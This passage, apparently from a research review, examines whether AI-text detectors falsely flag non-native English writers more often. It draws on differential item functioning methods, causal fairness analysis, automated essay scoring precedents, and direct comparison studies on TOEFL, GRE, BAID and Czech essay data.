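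A difference in essay length can produce a gap in false positive rates between native and non-native writers. Suppose that, in both groups, a detector flags 8 per cent of human-written essays shorter than 200 words and 2 per cent of longer ones. If 70 per cent of the non-native essays and 20 per cent of the native essays are short, the false positive rates are 6.2 per cent for non-native writers and 3.2 per cent for native writers. Matching the essays on length removes the gap.

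If the researcher gave the non-native writers a shorter assignment, the gap in flag rates is an artefact of the study, and matching on length correctly removes it. But if everyone had the same 30 minutes, the non-native writers may have written less because composing in a second language is slow. In that case, their language affected how often they were flagged by making their texts shorter, and matching on length would hide a disadvantage they will also face in timed exams. An analyst should therefore match on the assigned length and treat the length people actually wrote as a possible cause of the gap.

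### Perplexity

Many detectors respond to perplexity, so it is natural to ask whether they treat equally predictable texts alike. Such a detector gets the same evidence from two equally predictable essays, and it would be odd to call it biased for classifying them the same way. If a gap between native and non-native writers remained after matching on perplexity, that would also be an important finding, because it would suggest that the detector responds to some other feature of non-native writing. Park and colleagues suspect this may happen with trained classifiers.

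Matching writers on perplexity can hide a gap in false flags, because perplexity may be what produces the gap. Suppose a detector flags every text with a perplexity below 20, and 3 per cent of native essays and 15 per cent of non-native essays fall below that line. Non-native writers are then falsely flagged five times as often. But if the essays are matched on perplexity, the two groups show no difference at any level, because the detector flags every essay below 20 and none above it. This would be true even if half of all non-native essays fell below 20, so the matched comparison cannot be evidence that the gap is harmless.

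If a second-language writer's smaller vocabulary lowers a text's perplexity, and the low perplexity triggers the flag, then perplexity is a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Holding it fixed blocks that path. Studies that control for perplexity can therefore show whether some other path exists, but not whether non-native writers are worse off overall. The same is true of studies that control for typicality, the predictability of a text as represented inside the detector's own network.

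Exam researchers have run into this problem too. In *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025) use the computer's log of each test taker's actions to correct questions for DIF, some of which arises because older adults are less practised with computers. They point out that putting every feature of the log into the model would in theory eliminate DIF. However, the log usually predicts the answer perfectly, so the model would carry little information about the skill the question was meant to measure.

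Chen and colleagues instead search for the weighted combination of log features that minimizes what group membership still explains. This is reasonable when the goal is fairer scoring, but an auditor who chose matching variables for a detector this way would be selecting whichever ones made the gap between groups disappear.

The most extreme way to match two writers is to match on the text itself. *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a fairness score based on an old test for hiring discrimination, in which two equally qualified applicants of different sexes apply for the same job. The score measures how much a model's prediction changes when a person's recorded sex, race or other sensitive attribute is changed and the rest of the record stays the same. But a detector never receives a record of the writer's first language, so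 changing that record would not affect its output. Every detector would get a perfect score on every essay, including a detector that flagged all non-native writers and no native ones.

### DIF as a second dimension

Psychometricians have a general explanation for why the choice of matching variable can create or remove DIF. Suppose a question draws on the skill it is meant to measure, θ1, and also on another skill, θ2. The question treats everybody with the same pair of skills alike. If the analyst matches people on θ1 only, each group's chance of a correct answer is an average over the values of θ2 found in that group:

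Pr(Y = 1 | θ1, group) = average of Pr(Y = 1 | θ1, θ2) over that group's θ2 at that level of θ1

If the two groups have different amounts of θ2, the averages can differ and the question shows DIF.

Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, stress that differential item functioning requires two conditions. The question must draw on a skill it isn't meant to measure, and people matched on the intended skill must differ by group in that other skill. For example, story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level partly measure reading among fourth-graders, some of whom read below that level. The same problems mostly measure mathematics among fifth-graders who can all read them easily.

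They also report a 1994 simulation that shows how much DIF results depend on how people are matched. Its 30 questions ranged from ones that drew only on skill 1 to ones that drew only on skill 2. The reference group was stronger in skill 1 and the focal group in skill 2, each by two standard deviations. The researchers matched the same people on the same questions in four ways. When they matched on skill 1 alone, questions 9 to 30 showed DIF every time. When they matched on skill 2 alone, questions 1 to 23 did. When they matched on the total score, which weighted the skills equally, questions 1 to 9 and 22 to 30 showed DIF. When they divided people into 64 cells according to both skills, no question did.

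A question can show no DIF after matching on both skills even if one of those skills does not belong on the test. Chen and colleagues follow Roussos and Stout's *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm* (1996) in calling a second dimension "auxiliary" if the question is intended to measure it and "nuisance" if it is not. The label depends on the purpose of the test, as with the question about breast cancer. An analyst should match on auxiliary dimensions because the score is supposed to reflect differences in them. Matching on a nuisance dimension can still help explain why a question shows DIF, but the DIF remains a fault in the question.

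This account gives a stricter answer for detectors than for exams. The intended dimension is authorship, which does not vary among human-written essays. If a detector flags some human essays and not others, the cause must therefore be a nuisance dimension or chance. Vocabulary, predictability, quality and length are all nuisance dimensions, however well they explain the flags.

The answer could change if the detector had another purpose. A language-testing company might want to identify examinees who recite memorised model essays, since their scores are a poor measure of their English. Predictable, formulaic prose would then be partly relevant to the decision. But the company would have to tell examinees that it was checking for memorisation, and report the result as suspected memorisation rather than AI use, because people can write formulaic prose without AI.

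Matching on every relevant skill does not always remove DIF, either. In another of Ackerman and Ma's simulations, the two groups had identical skills but approached four of the 30 questions differently. On those questions, only the reference group could make up for weakness in one skill with strength in the other. The tests found DIF on three of the four in 65 to 85 per cent of runs, and earlier work had found that matching on both skills did not eliminate this kind of DIF. Similarly, two writers with equal vocabularies and equal grades may still produce different prose if a teacher taught one of them to build essays from stock phrases.

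### Matching on the verdicts of other detectors

An analyst might run a dozen detectors on each essay and match writers by the number of flags, as test makers match people by total score. If one detector flags non-native writers more often than native writers with the same number of flags from the other detectors, that detector would seem to be the biased one.

Matching on other detectors' verdicts works only if those detectors are fair on the whole. Suppose ten detectors all flag the same essays, 3 per cent of those by native writers and 15 per cent of those by non-native writers. To test the tenth, the analyst matches essays on the verdicts of the other nine. In both groups, essays with nine flags always receive a tenth, and essays with none never do. The tenth detector therefore shows no DIF, and neither would any of the others if tested the same way. Real detectors agree less closely,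 so matching would hide only some of the shared bias, but the analyst would not know how much.

Circular matching can also make a better detector look biased. Suppose a company corrects the tenth detector so that it flags 3 per cent of non-native writers, the same rate as for native writers, by no longer flagging four-fifths of the non-native essays it used to flag. Among essays that the other nine detectors all flag, it now flags every essay by a native writer but only a fifth of those by non-native writers. The analysis would show severe DIF against native writers, even though this is the only detector of the ten with equal false positive rates.

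Test makers reduce this problem by matching on "anchor" questions they believe are free of DIF. Suk and Lyu's method requires anchors. In their simulations, 60 anchors gave results close to those obtained with the true ability, but 30 were hardly enough, because measurement error made the results diverge more. An analyst would struggle to find 30 detectors, let alone 30 known to be fair.

When no fair questions are available, Chen and colleagues start from a biased estimate of ability, correct it, and repeat the process until the estimate stops changing. If all the detectors are biased in the same direction, the estimate could stop changing while it is still biased.

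Xu and colleagues' method has a similar limit. It treats predictive models as students and the people being judged as exam questions, and estimates each model's "ability" to make fair predictions. They state that the method cannot work properly if all the models are equally fair or unfair, because it learns from the differences between them. A ranking of detectors could show which was least unfair to non-native writers, but not whether any was fair enough to use.

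The analyst can avoid this circularity by using evidence about authorship that doesn't come from the detectors. That evidence shows which flags are false, so the analyst doesn't need the detectors' combined verdict.

### Causal accounts of unfairness

Even a well-chosen match does not reveal what causes a gap. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, argues that DIF and equalized odds can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. Suk recommends drawing a causal diagram and deciding which paths are acceptable. On an exam, Suk accepts a path from group through ability to the answer, because the exam is supposed to measure ability, but considers a direct path from group to answer unfair.

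A detector is meant to measure whether a human or an AI wrote a text, much as a test is meant to measure ability. Authorship in this sense is the same for all human-written essays, so it can't explain a gap in detector scores between native and non-native writers. Anyone who defends the gap has to justify why some other difference between the essays, in quality, length or perplexity, should affect the score.

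Kilbertus and colleagues show why data alone cannot establish the diagram. They call discrimination "unresolved" if group membership influences a decision along a path that no resolving variable blocks. They prove that no criterion based only on the observed groups, features, outcomes and decisions can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates in this way, because different causal structures can produce identical data. The analyst can sometimes settle the question by making further assumptions.

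Suppose that first language, essay quality and vocabulary are all correlated, and that a detector responds only to vocabulary. Weak writers may have fewer words to choose from, or graders may mark essays down for using few words, and the correlations could be the same either way. Matching writers on essay quality holds one cause of the flags fixed in the first case, but in the second it holds fixed only a side effect of the vocabulary that triggered the detector.

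Causal definitions of DIF also raise the problem of what it means to change somebody's group. *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* defines causal DIF as the difference in how an item functions between a hypothetical world where people were assigned to one group and one where they were assigned to the other. This is hard to interpret when the groups are defined by first language, because a writer from Seoul who had grown up speaking English would probably also have had different schools, books and opinions.

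Suk and Lyu respond by splitting group membership into parts that could in principle be changed. They discuss a 2019 New York algebra question that required pupils to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three. Being an English learner affects the answer partly through knowledge of English words, which is irrelevant to algebra. It also affects how well pupils can follow lessons in English, and so how much algebra they learn. A teacher could change the word knowledge with a short lesson on "bi-" and "tri-" before the exam, and a school could change how much algebra pupils learn by teaching mathematics in their first language. Separable DIF is Suk and Lyu's term for the effect of changing only the irrelevant part, among pupils with the same ability in algebra.

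Suk and Lyu tried the approach on a 12-question mathematics test taken by 2,200 American adults. Two of the questions used number words, a "quarter" of a mile in one and a "dozen" books in the other. Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression both showed DIF on these questions in favour of people with a stronger English background. The effect remained on both after Suk and Lyu adjusted for income and college education (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012), and they attribute it to vocabulary. However, they had used vocabulary scores to divide people into stronger and weaker English backgrounds. The data cannot separate vocabulary from other things that go with it, such as how much people read, so the attribution depends on the assumptions in the diagram.

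An analyst could similarly split "non-native writer" into vocabulary size, reliance on taught phrases and habits of sentence structure. Suk and Lyu's main method assumes that each part coincides exactly with the group, which would mean that every English learner has a small vocabulary and no native speaker does. That is plainly untrue of writers, and Suk and Lyu note that such data need a different analysis. But the exceptions are useful, because comparing flag rates for non-native writers with large vocabularies and native writers with small ones would show whether vocabulary or some other part of the label matters.

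The analyst would need many such writers. Suk and Lyu simulated exams on which the groups differed in ability. Their method detected a constant effect 13 per cent of the time with 1,000 people and 78 per cent with 4,000. False flags are usually much rarer than correct answers, so a study of a detector would probably need more people. It may be easier to change the essays, for instance by replacing common words with rarer ones, than to find enough writers who differ in the right way.

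## Precedents from essay tests and automated essay scoring

A detector is more like an automated essay scorer than an exam question, since the scorer also takes a finished piece of writing and returns a number. Researchers at ETS began adapting DIF to written answers in the early 1990s and later ran similar checks on scoring programs. They needed a way to match writers who had produced only one or two essays, and a standard for judging the programs.

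### Finding a score to match on

Dorans and Schmitt (1991), in *Constructed Response and Differential Item Functioning*, explain that testing a written answer for DIF requires a scoring rule and a matching variable on which the groups are comparable. A multiple-choice test supplies both, since each answer is right or wrong and the total over dozens of questions is a fairly reliable measure of ability. The writing section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, had only two essays until September 2023, when ETS cut it to one. An analyst studying one of the two essays could match test takers only on their score on the other.

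The matching score can come from another test, but analysts have often been unsure which one to use. Moses (2013), in *Constructed-Response (CR) Differential Item Functioning (DIF) Evaluations*, reports that most testing programmes with written or spoken answers did not routinely check them for DIF, partly because of this uncertainty.

Moses's analysis of the TOEIC writing test, which measures workplace English, shows how much the choice of matching score can matter. The test has eight tasks, and 436 women and 240 men took it. On one task, replying to a written request, women averaged 0.36 points more than men on a scale that went up to 4. Moses matched women and men on four versions of the total score, which differed in whether they included the task under study and whether they corrected for measurement error. For the same answers, the DIF estimate ranged from 0.20 points against women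 to 0.24 points in their favour. The two versions that earlier research most recommends gave estimates of 0.04 points against women and 0.12 points in their favour.

The estimates varied so much partly because the matching scores were unreliable. Without the task under study, the total had a reliability of only 0.31, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Unreliable scores cause trouble when the groups have different averages. Suppose graders mark essays out of 100 with a reliability of 0.4, and the average is 70 for native writers and 60 for non-native writers. A standard estimate of a writer's true level is

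group average + reliability × (mark − group average)

For a mark of 65, this gives 68 for a native writer and 62 for a non-native writer. The native writer is probably more able, but an analyst who matched the two on their marks would treat them as equal. If a detector flagged weaker writers more often, the analysis would show DIF against non-native writers, even if the detector treated writers of truly equal ability alike. Using several marks per writer would reduce the problem.

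### The GRE prompt study

Broer, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Ensuring the Fairness of GRE Writing Prompts*, looked for DIF in the GRE's essay prompts. They studied 109 "issue" prompts, which ask the writer to take a position, and 117 "argument" prompts, which ask for a critique of someone else's reasoning. The data covered 397,806 people who took the test between October 2002 and October 2003. The researchers compared test takers by gender, ethnicity, and whether English was their best language.

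The researchers matched people on a combination of their multiple-choice verbal score and the mark for their other essay. They tried two versions, one that weighted the parts equally and one that gave the single essay much less weight, according to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014). They then applied three methods that can handle marks from 1 to 6: the Mantel test (an extension of Mantel-Haenszel), an adapted form of logistic regression, and polySTAND (an extension of standardisation).

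Broer and colleagues found moderate DIF against people whose best language was not English on some issue prompts, but they found no prompt with DIF large enough to justify removing it. According to the summary, the analyses left out people whose best language was not English, but this presumably applied only to the comparisons by gender and ethnicity. The three methods largely agreed, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between their DIF values. But they all used the same matching scores, so their agreement does not rule out a fault in those scores.

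The design is also better at finding unusual prompts than at judging essay marking as a whole. If graders penalised second-language writers on every essay, the mark for the other essay would include the penalty too, and matching on it would hide part of the unfairness. A testing company could use the same design to find and drop prompts on which a detector falsely flags unusually many non-native writers. It would need another kind of study to find out whether the detector was fair on the remaining prompts.

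### Testing a text feature instead of a verdict

ETS scores essays by machine with a program called e-rater. It measures features such as grammatical errors, word length, vocabulary and organisation, then adds them up using weights that developers derive from essays already marked by people. An analyst can therefore test each feature separately. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, extend DIF to features in this way. A feature shows differential feature functioning if its average differs by group among essays of equal quality:

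average of (feature | quality, focal group) ≠ average of (feature | quality, reference group)

Suppose that among essays that human raters score 4, those by men contain longer words than those by women. A program that rewards long words would score the men's essays higher, although the raters saw no difference in quality.

Perplexity is also a feature, so an analyst could compare it between native and non-native essays that received the same mark. If non-native essays had lower perplexity overall but not at equal marks, the cause would probably be something common to weaker essays from both groups. If the difference remained at equal marks, the analyst could look for features specific to second-language writing, such as a reliance on common phrases.

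Comparing the two groups' perplexity also takes far fewer essays than comparing their flag rates, because every essay has a perplexity but a good detector flags very few human essays. Suppose that perplexity, on a suitable scale, follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that a threshold flags 1 per cent of native essays and 2 per cent of non-native ones. The two curves are then about 0.27 standard deviations apart. A researcher would need about 210 essays per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, but about 2,300 per group to detect the difference in flag rates.

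However, a gap in average perplexity does not always produce a gap in flags. Only the most predictable essays fall below the threshold, and two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of such essays if perplexity varies more in one group. An analyst should therefore compare the full distributions, especially near the threshold.

The method could also test whether part of a detector works as intended. Binoculars divides perplexity by cross-perplexity to adjust for unusual topics. If equally good native and non-native essays differed in perplexity but not in this ratio, that would suggest the division also corrects for differences in language background.

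### When e-rater and human raters disagree

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated why e-rater and human raters gave some groups different average scores on the GRE. Wendler and Bridgeman's volume summarises an earlier version of the work, with these results for issue essays written in 2009 and 2010:

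| Test centre | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

ETS regards differences of 0.10 or less as very small, and only the difference for mainland China is larger than that. The researchers found no cause for concern when they compared people by whether English was their best language, so an analyst who used only that broad grouping would have missed the largest gap.

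Differences like these can arise even if a scoring program has no bias. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, simulated such a program using marks for spoken English from speakers of six languages. Their program added random noise to the human score and never used the speaker's first language. It still scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high. An imperfect scorer tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle, and the German speakers had unusually high scores and the Japanese speakers unusually low ones. When the researchers sampled speakers so that every language had the same spread of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02.

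This effect cannot explain much of the gap for mainland China. If it did, e-rater would have raised scores at least as much for test takers in Korea and Taiwan, who had even lower average scores from human raters, but it did not.

In another study in Wendler and Bridgeman's volume, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali suggest that memorised text is the main cause of the gap. Coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical prose. Human raters mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognise it. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where stock passages are harder to fit in, and it was absent in Taiwan, where many test takers speak the same language as those in mainland China. The evidence is indirect because the study did not measure how much text people had memorised.

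Essay length probably also contributed. On the issue task, test takers in China wrote longer essays than average, with more language errors but higher e-rater scores for vocabulary and organisation. Five expert raters re-marked 403 essays, from several groups, on which e-rater and the original raters had disagreed most. Their review suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave length too much weight and sometimes gave content too little. Ramineni and Williamson add that human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For instance, a rater might refuse to give a high mark to any essay that ignored the question, but in a weighted sum enough length and vocabulary can offset almost any weakness.

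Memorised prose helped these writers with e-rater, but it could hurt them with a detector, because stock phrases are predictable.

ETS limited the harm by keeping e-rater's score out of the final mark. A person marks each essay, and e-rater is used to check that mark. If the two scores differ by more than half a point, a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. In ETS's trials, 40 to 50 per cent of essays still needed more than one human mark.

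### Machine-learning measurement bias

Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, extend DIF to any trained model that measures something about people. Their main example is software that infers personality from social media posts or video interviews. Developers train such a model to reproduce a "ground truth", such as people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Tay and colleagues define machine-learning measurement bias as differential functioning of the trained model between groups, and describe two signs of it.

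One sign is that the model gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same ground truth. A detector's ground truth is either human or AI, so checking for this sign is much the same as testing for separation.

The other sign is that the model is less accurate for one group, which can happen even when false positive rates are equal. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 2 per cent of human texts in both groups but catch 90 per cent of the AI texts that native writers submit and only 60 per cent of those that non-native writers submit.

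A detector can be equally accurate for native and non-native writers and still be unfair. Suppose an analyst tests a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts from each group. For native writers, it wrongly flags 20 human texts and misses 100 AI texts. For non-native writers, it wrongly flags 100 human texts and misses 20 AI texts. It makes 120 errors in each group, so it is 94 per cent accurate for both, but it falsely accuses non-native writers five times as often.

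Average errors can be just as misleading for an essay scorer. Loukina and colleagues also built a deliberately unfair program that used only a speaker's home country and where they took the test. It gave people roughly the average score for their background, so too-high and too-low scores nearly cancelled out within each language. First language accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in its errors. Among speakers with the same human score, it accounted for about 21 per cent, which made the unfairness obvious.

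### Human ratings and authorship

These checks on scoring programs treat human ratings as the correct answer, although raters make mistakes too. In Loukina and colleagues' data, two raters' scores for the same spoken answers correlated at only 0.66. Tay and colleagues warn that a model trained on a flawed ground truth will make flawed predictions. If raters are too harsh on non-native writers, a program that copies them will still look fair on these checks. But raters can at least judge quality from the essay itself, so ETS can send a disputed essay to another rater.

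Authorship depends on how a text was produced, and a student and a language model could write the same paragraph. It would deserve the same mark in both cases, but flagging it as AI-written would be wrong if the student wrote it, and a reader could not tell from the text alone. A university could ask a second person to review every flagged essay, as ETS does when e-rater disagrees with a rater, but that person would need evidence from outside the text, such as drafts or a recording of the writing session.

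Researchers who use essays written under supervision or before ChatGPT can be more certain who wrote each one than any rater can be about its quality. A university checking its own students' work usually cannot find out which of last month's flags were false, whereas ETS can have people re-mark a sample of last month's GRE essays to see where e-rater went wrong. The university has to estimate the detector's error rates from tests on other people's essays, and those writers may differ from its students in first language, proficiency or the kind of assignment they had.

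## Studies that compare native and non-native writers directly

The most direct way to test a detector for bias is to run it on texts known to be written by people, some native and some non-native writers, and compare the false positive rates. Five studies did this between 2023 and 2026. One reported a gap of 56 percentage points, and the others found a much smaller gap or none.

### TOEFL essays and American school essays

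In March 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used online detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. For non-native writing, they used 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum, all from 2020 or earlier. For native writing, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders from a dataset that the Hewlett Foundation had released for an automated essay scoring competition. Some press accounts give 99 American essays, but the published version and Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* both give 88.

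On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. The average rates give an odds ratio of about 29, but in DIF terms this difference is impact, because the researchers matched the two groups only on human authorship.

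Later in 2023, *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to call detectors biased. It cited Turnitin's objection that Liang and colleagues' finding of bias rested on only 91 texts of under 150 words. Liang and colleagues had not tested Turnitin's detector, and Turnitin had found no such bias in its own tests on larger sets of longer texts.

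The small sample makes the estimate imprecise, but it cannot explain a gap this wide. If a single detector flagged 61 per cent of 91 essays and 5 per cent of 88, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 45 to 67 percentage points. The texts' short length is a stronger objection, because detectors are less reliable on short texts. Length was also only one of several ways the groups could have differed.

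### Differences besides first language

Eighth-graders are usually 13 or 14, while most people take the TOEFL to apply to a university. A Czech study, *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much a few years can matter. It measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower value again means more predictable text. Essays by native Czech pupils from the fifth grade upwards averaged 3.19, and those by native pupils aged 16 to 18 averaged 2.85, a difference of 0.34. With the same language model, the American eighth-graders' essays averaged 2.99 and the TOEFL essays 2.50, a difference of 0.49.

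This comparison is rough because the older Czech group had only 29 essays, which were also longer. Still, age and schooling might explain much of the difference in predictability that Liang and colleagues attributed to writing in a second language.

The two groups also answered different prompts, and the researchers do not report matching the essays on length. People who post essays on a forum are not a random sample of examinees, and they may post model answers or work that a teacher has corrected. Some of the essays may contain memorised passages, like those that probably raised e-rater's scores for GRE essays from mainland China. A sample drawn only from a Chinese forum could therefore reflect a local style of test preparation more than non-native writing in general.

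Liang and colleagues partly answer the objection about age. They report a near-zero error rate on 70 American college admission essays, whose writers were probably mostly 17 or 18. However, they collected the essays from websites that advise applicants, and writing a polished personal story is a very different task from answering an exam question.

### Rewriting the essays

To test whether word choice was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker. The average false positive rate fell from 61 to 12 per cent, perplexity rose, and the seven detectors unanimously flagged only one essay. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the wording of the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. The detectors then flagged 57 per cent of those essays, up from 5 per cent.

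The TOEFL result is strong evidence because the detectors flagged the essays less often even though rewriting had made them partly AI-written. The effect of the new words must therefore have outweighed any trace of ChatGPT. The result for the American essays is weaker evidence because ChatGPT produced the final wording, so the detectors may have been right to flag it. Park and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using manuscripts that human editors revised.

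Even the TOEFL result shows only that richer vocabulary lowers a detector's score. It does not show that narrow vocabulary was the difference between the TOEFL writers and the American pupils, because richer vocabulary also lowers the scores of text with no human author. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then revise them in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100 to 13 per cent.

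Liang and colleagues came closest to matching writers in a separate analysis of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those by authors in English-speaking countries (p = 0.035). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for review ratings (p = 0.033).

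This adjustment resembles matching on quality, although reviewers rate the research more than the prose. The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers describe a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.07. Because the analysis measured perplexity, it cannot show how many of these authors a detector would have flagged.

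### When both groups take the same test

Jiang and three colleagues at ETS removed several of these differences in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024) by comparing native and non-native writers who had all taken the GRE. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) summarise the data in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* as 10,000 essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, on 50 GRE prompts. The researchers at ETS trained detectors on e-rater's linguistic features and on perplexity, measured with the older model GPT-2. The best detector was almost 100 per cent accurate on essays held back from training, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

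A detector can therefore use perplexity without a visible gap between native and non-native writers. This may be because e-rater also counts grammatical errors, which ChatGPT rarely makes. A detector trained on both perplexity and error counts could learn that a predictable essay with several mistakes is probably human. That would protect many second-language writers, but would do less for those who write plainly and make almost no errors.

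With accuracy this high, any gap between the groups must be small in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates could still be large. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 of 1,000 essays by native writers and 6 of 1,000 by non-native writers would classify 99.6 per cent of the 2,000 essays correctly. With so few flags, the threefold difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.29).

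The GRE study is good evidence that developers can build a detector without a large gap between native and non-native writers, but much weaker evidence about detectors on the market. ETS trained and tested its detectors on essays from the same exam, while a commercial detector has to work on unfamiliar assignments by writers who may be missing from its training data. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024) notes that accuracy generally depends on the context and on the samples used for contrast. The ETS result doesn't contradict that of Liang and colleagues, since the two studies tested different detectors on different essays.

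Zu and colleagues provide further evidence that suitable training data helps. They used essays of at least 100 words, written in ten minutes for an English proficiency test, so most of the writers were presumably non-native. After training on such essays, their eight detectors each wrongly flagged between 1 and 41 of 1,000 human-written essays. Detectors can therefore recognise short, timed essays by second-language writers as human. However, the researchers had no native comparison group and left fairness between groups to future work.

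Hao, one of Jiang's co-authors, uses the GRE result to argue in a 2026 review that carefully developed detectors need not be biased, and that institutions should therefore regulate detectors instead of banning them. Hao also accepts that standardised exams are the easier case, because the prompts are fixed, the writing is supervised, and the testing company has a large stock of authentic essays. Detectors used elsewhere may still have unequal error rates for second-language writers.

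Hao trained a detector for each of several OpenAI models, using 300 of the model's essays and 100 human ones, then tested it on essays from the other models. Most of the detectors worked well across the GPT-4 generation but poorly on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked well. Developers will therefore need to retrain detectors as new models appear, which is a reason to repeat fairness tests.

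Retraining can also change how a detector treats human writing. Zu and colleagues trained one type of detector on different sets of AI essays. It wrongly flagged 22 of 1,000 human essays when trained on GPT-3.5 essays, 32 when trained on GPT-4 essays, and 41 when trained on both. Each new version of a detector therefore needs its own test for bias, even if an earlier version showed none.

### English learners in American schools

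*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) also compared pupils who wrote for the same kind of test. BAID is a large collection of texts for testing detectors for many kinds of bias. One part contains persuasive essays from standardised writing assessments, about 4,000 by pupils whom American schools classed as English language learners and about 4,000 by other pupils. The researchers ran four openly available detectors at their default thresholds and reported the share of human essays that each correctly recognised as human (recall). The false positive rate is 1 minus that share.

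Desklib, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the English learners' essays and 15 per cent of the others. The odds ratio is about 1.7, or 1.24 on the ETS scale. That would be large enough for class B if it came from a matched comparison. Radar, another trained classifier, wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the English learners' essays and 35 per cent of the others.

The results for the other two detectors, E5-small and ZipPy, are hard to use because the recall figures suggest a disadvantage for English learners, while the precision figures for the paired AI texts imply the reverse. Both detectors also wrongly flag more than two-thirds of the essays in each group, so neither would be suitable for such essays.

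English learners and their classmates are much closer in age and task than the two groups in Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, but a gap of 8 points remained with Desklib. Basu and colleagues did not match the pupils on proficiency, essay length or prompt, so any of these could have contributed to the gap. The pupils who were not English learners had a false positive rate of at least 15 per cent with every detector, compared with an average of 5 per cent for the American pupils in Liang and colleagues' study, so low error rates on American school essays evidently depend on the detector.

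BAID also contains short social media posts and text messages in different varieties of English. Desklib wrongly flagged 80 per cent of the posts in African American Vernacular English, 74 per cent of the messages in Singaporean English and 65 per cent of the texts in Standard American English. These texts came from different sources, so they differed in more than dialect. Many of the wrongly flagged writers were probably native speakers.

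### Czech essays and a newer detector

Al Ali and colleagues tested whether the pattern also appears in Czech. They compared 450 essays by foreign students who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar file size by native pupils. They also compared 29 essays by proficient non-native writers with 29 by native pupils aged 16 to 18.

The non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19. Among the advanced writers, the averages were 2.97 and 2.85, and the difference was not significant. The researchers explain the result by noting that a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical and spelling errors make it less so. Czech words change their endings often, which gives learners many chances to make mistakes, and in these essays the errors seem to have had a larger effect than the limited vocabulary.

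The researchers then tried three kinds of detector: a simple classifier based on which words a text contains, a classifier they built from the Czech language model RobeCzech, and the commercial product Plagramme. The table gives the percentage of human essays that each flagged.

| Detector | Non-native students | Native pupils | Advanced non-native writers | Native pupils aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
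| Word-based classifier | 8.7 | 6.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| RobeCzech classifier | 32.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Plagramme | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

None of these detectors was consistently harsher on non-native writers, but the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. The RobeCzech classifier made too many mistakes for any school to use, and Plagramme judged only 100 essays from each of the larger groups. It flagged 2 non-native essays and 1 native essay, which is compatible with anything from a gap of about 4 percentage points in favour of non-native writers to one of about 6 points against them. The native writers were also schoolchildren, so the groups may again differ in age.

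An earlier version of the RobeCzech classifier flagged 47.6 per cent of the non-native essays and 28.4 per cent of the native ones. The researchers then noticed that the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for native pupils rose to 57.6 per cent, higher than the rate for non-native students. The figures in the table come from a version that they retrained with random characters and spacing to make it less sensitive to formatting. Any study that takes its native and non-native essays from different archives risks mistaking differences between the sources for bias.

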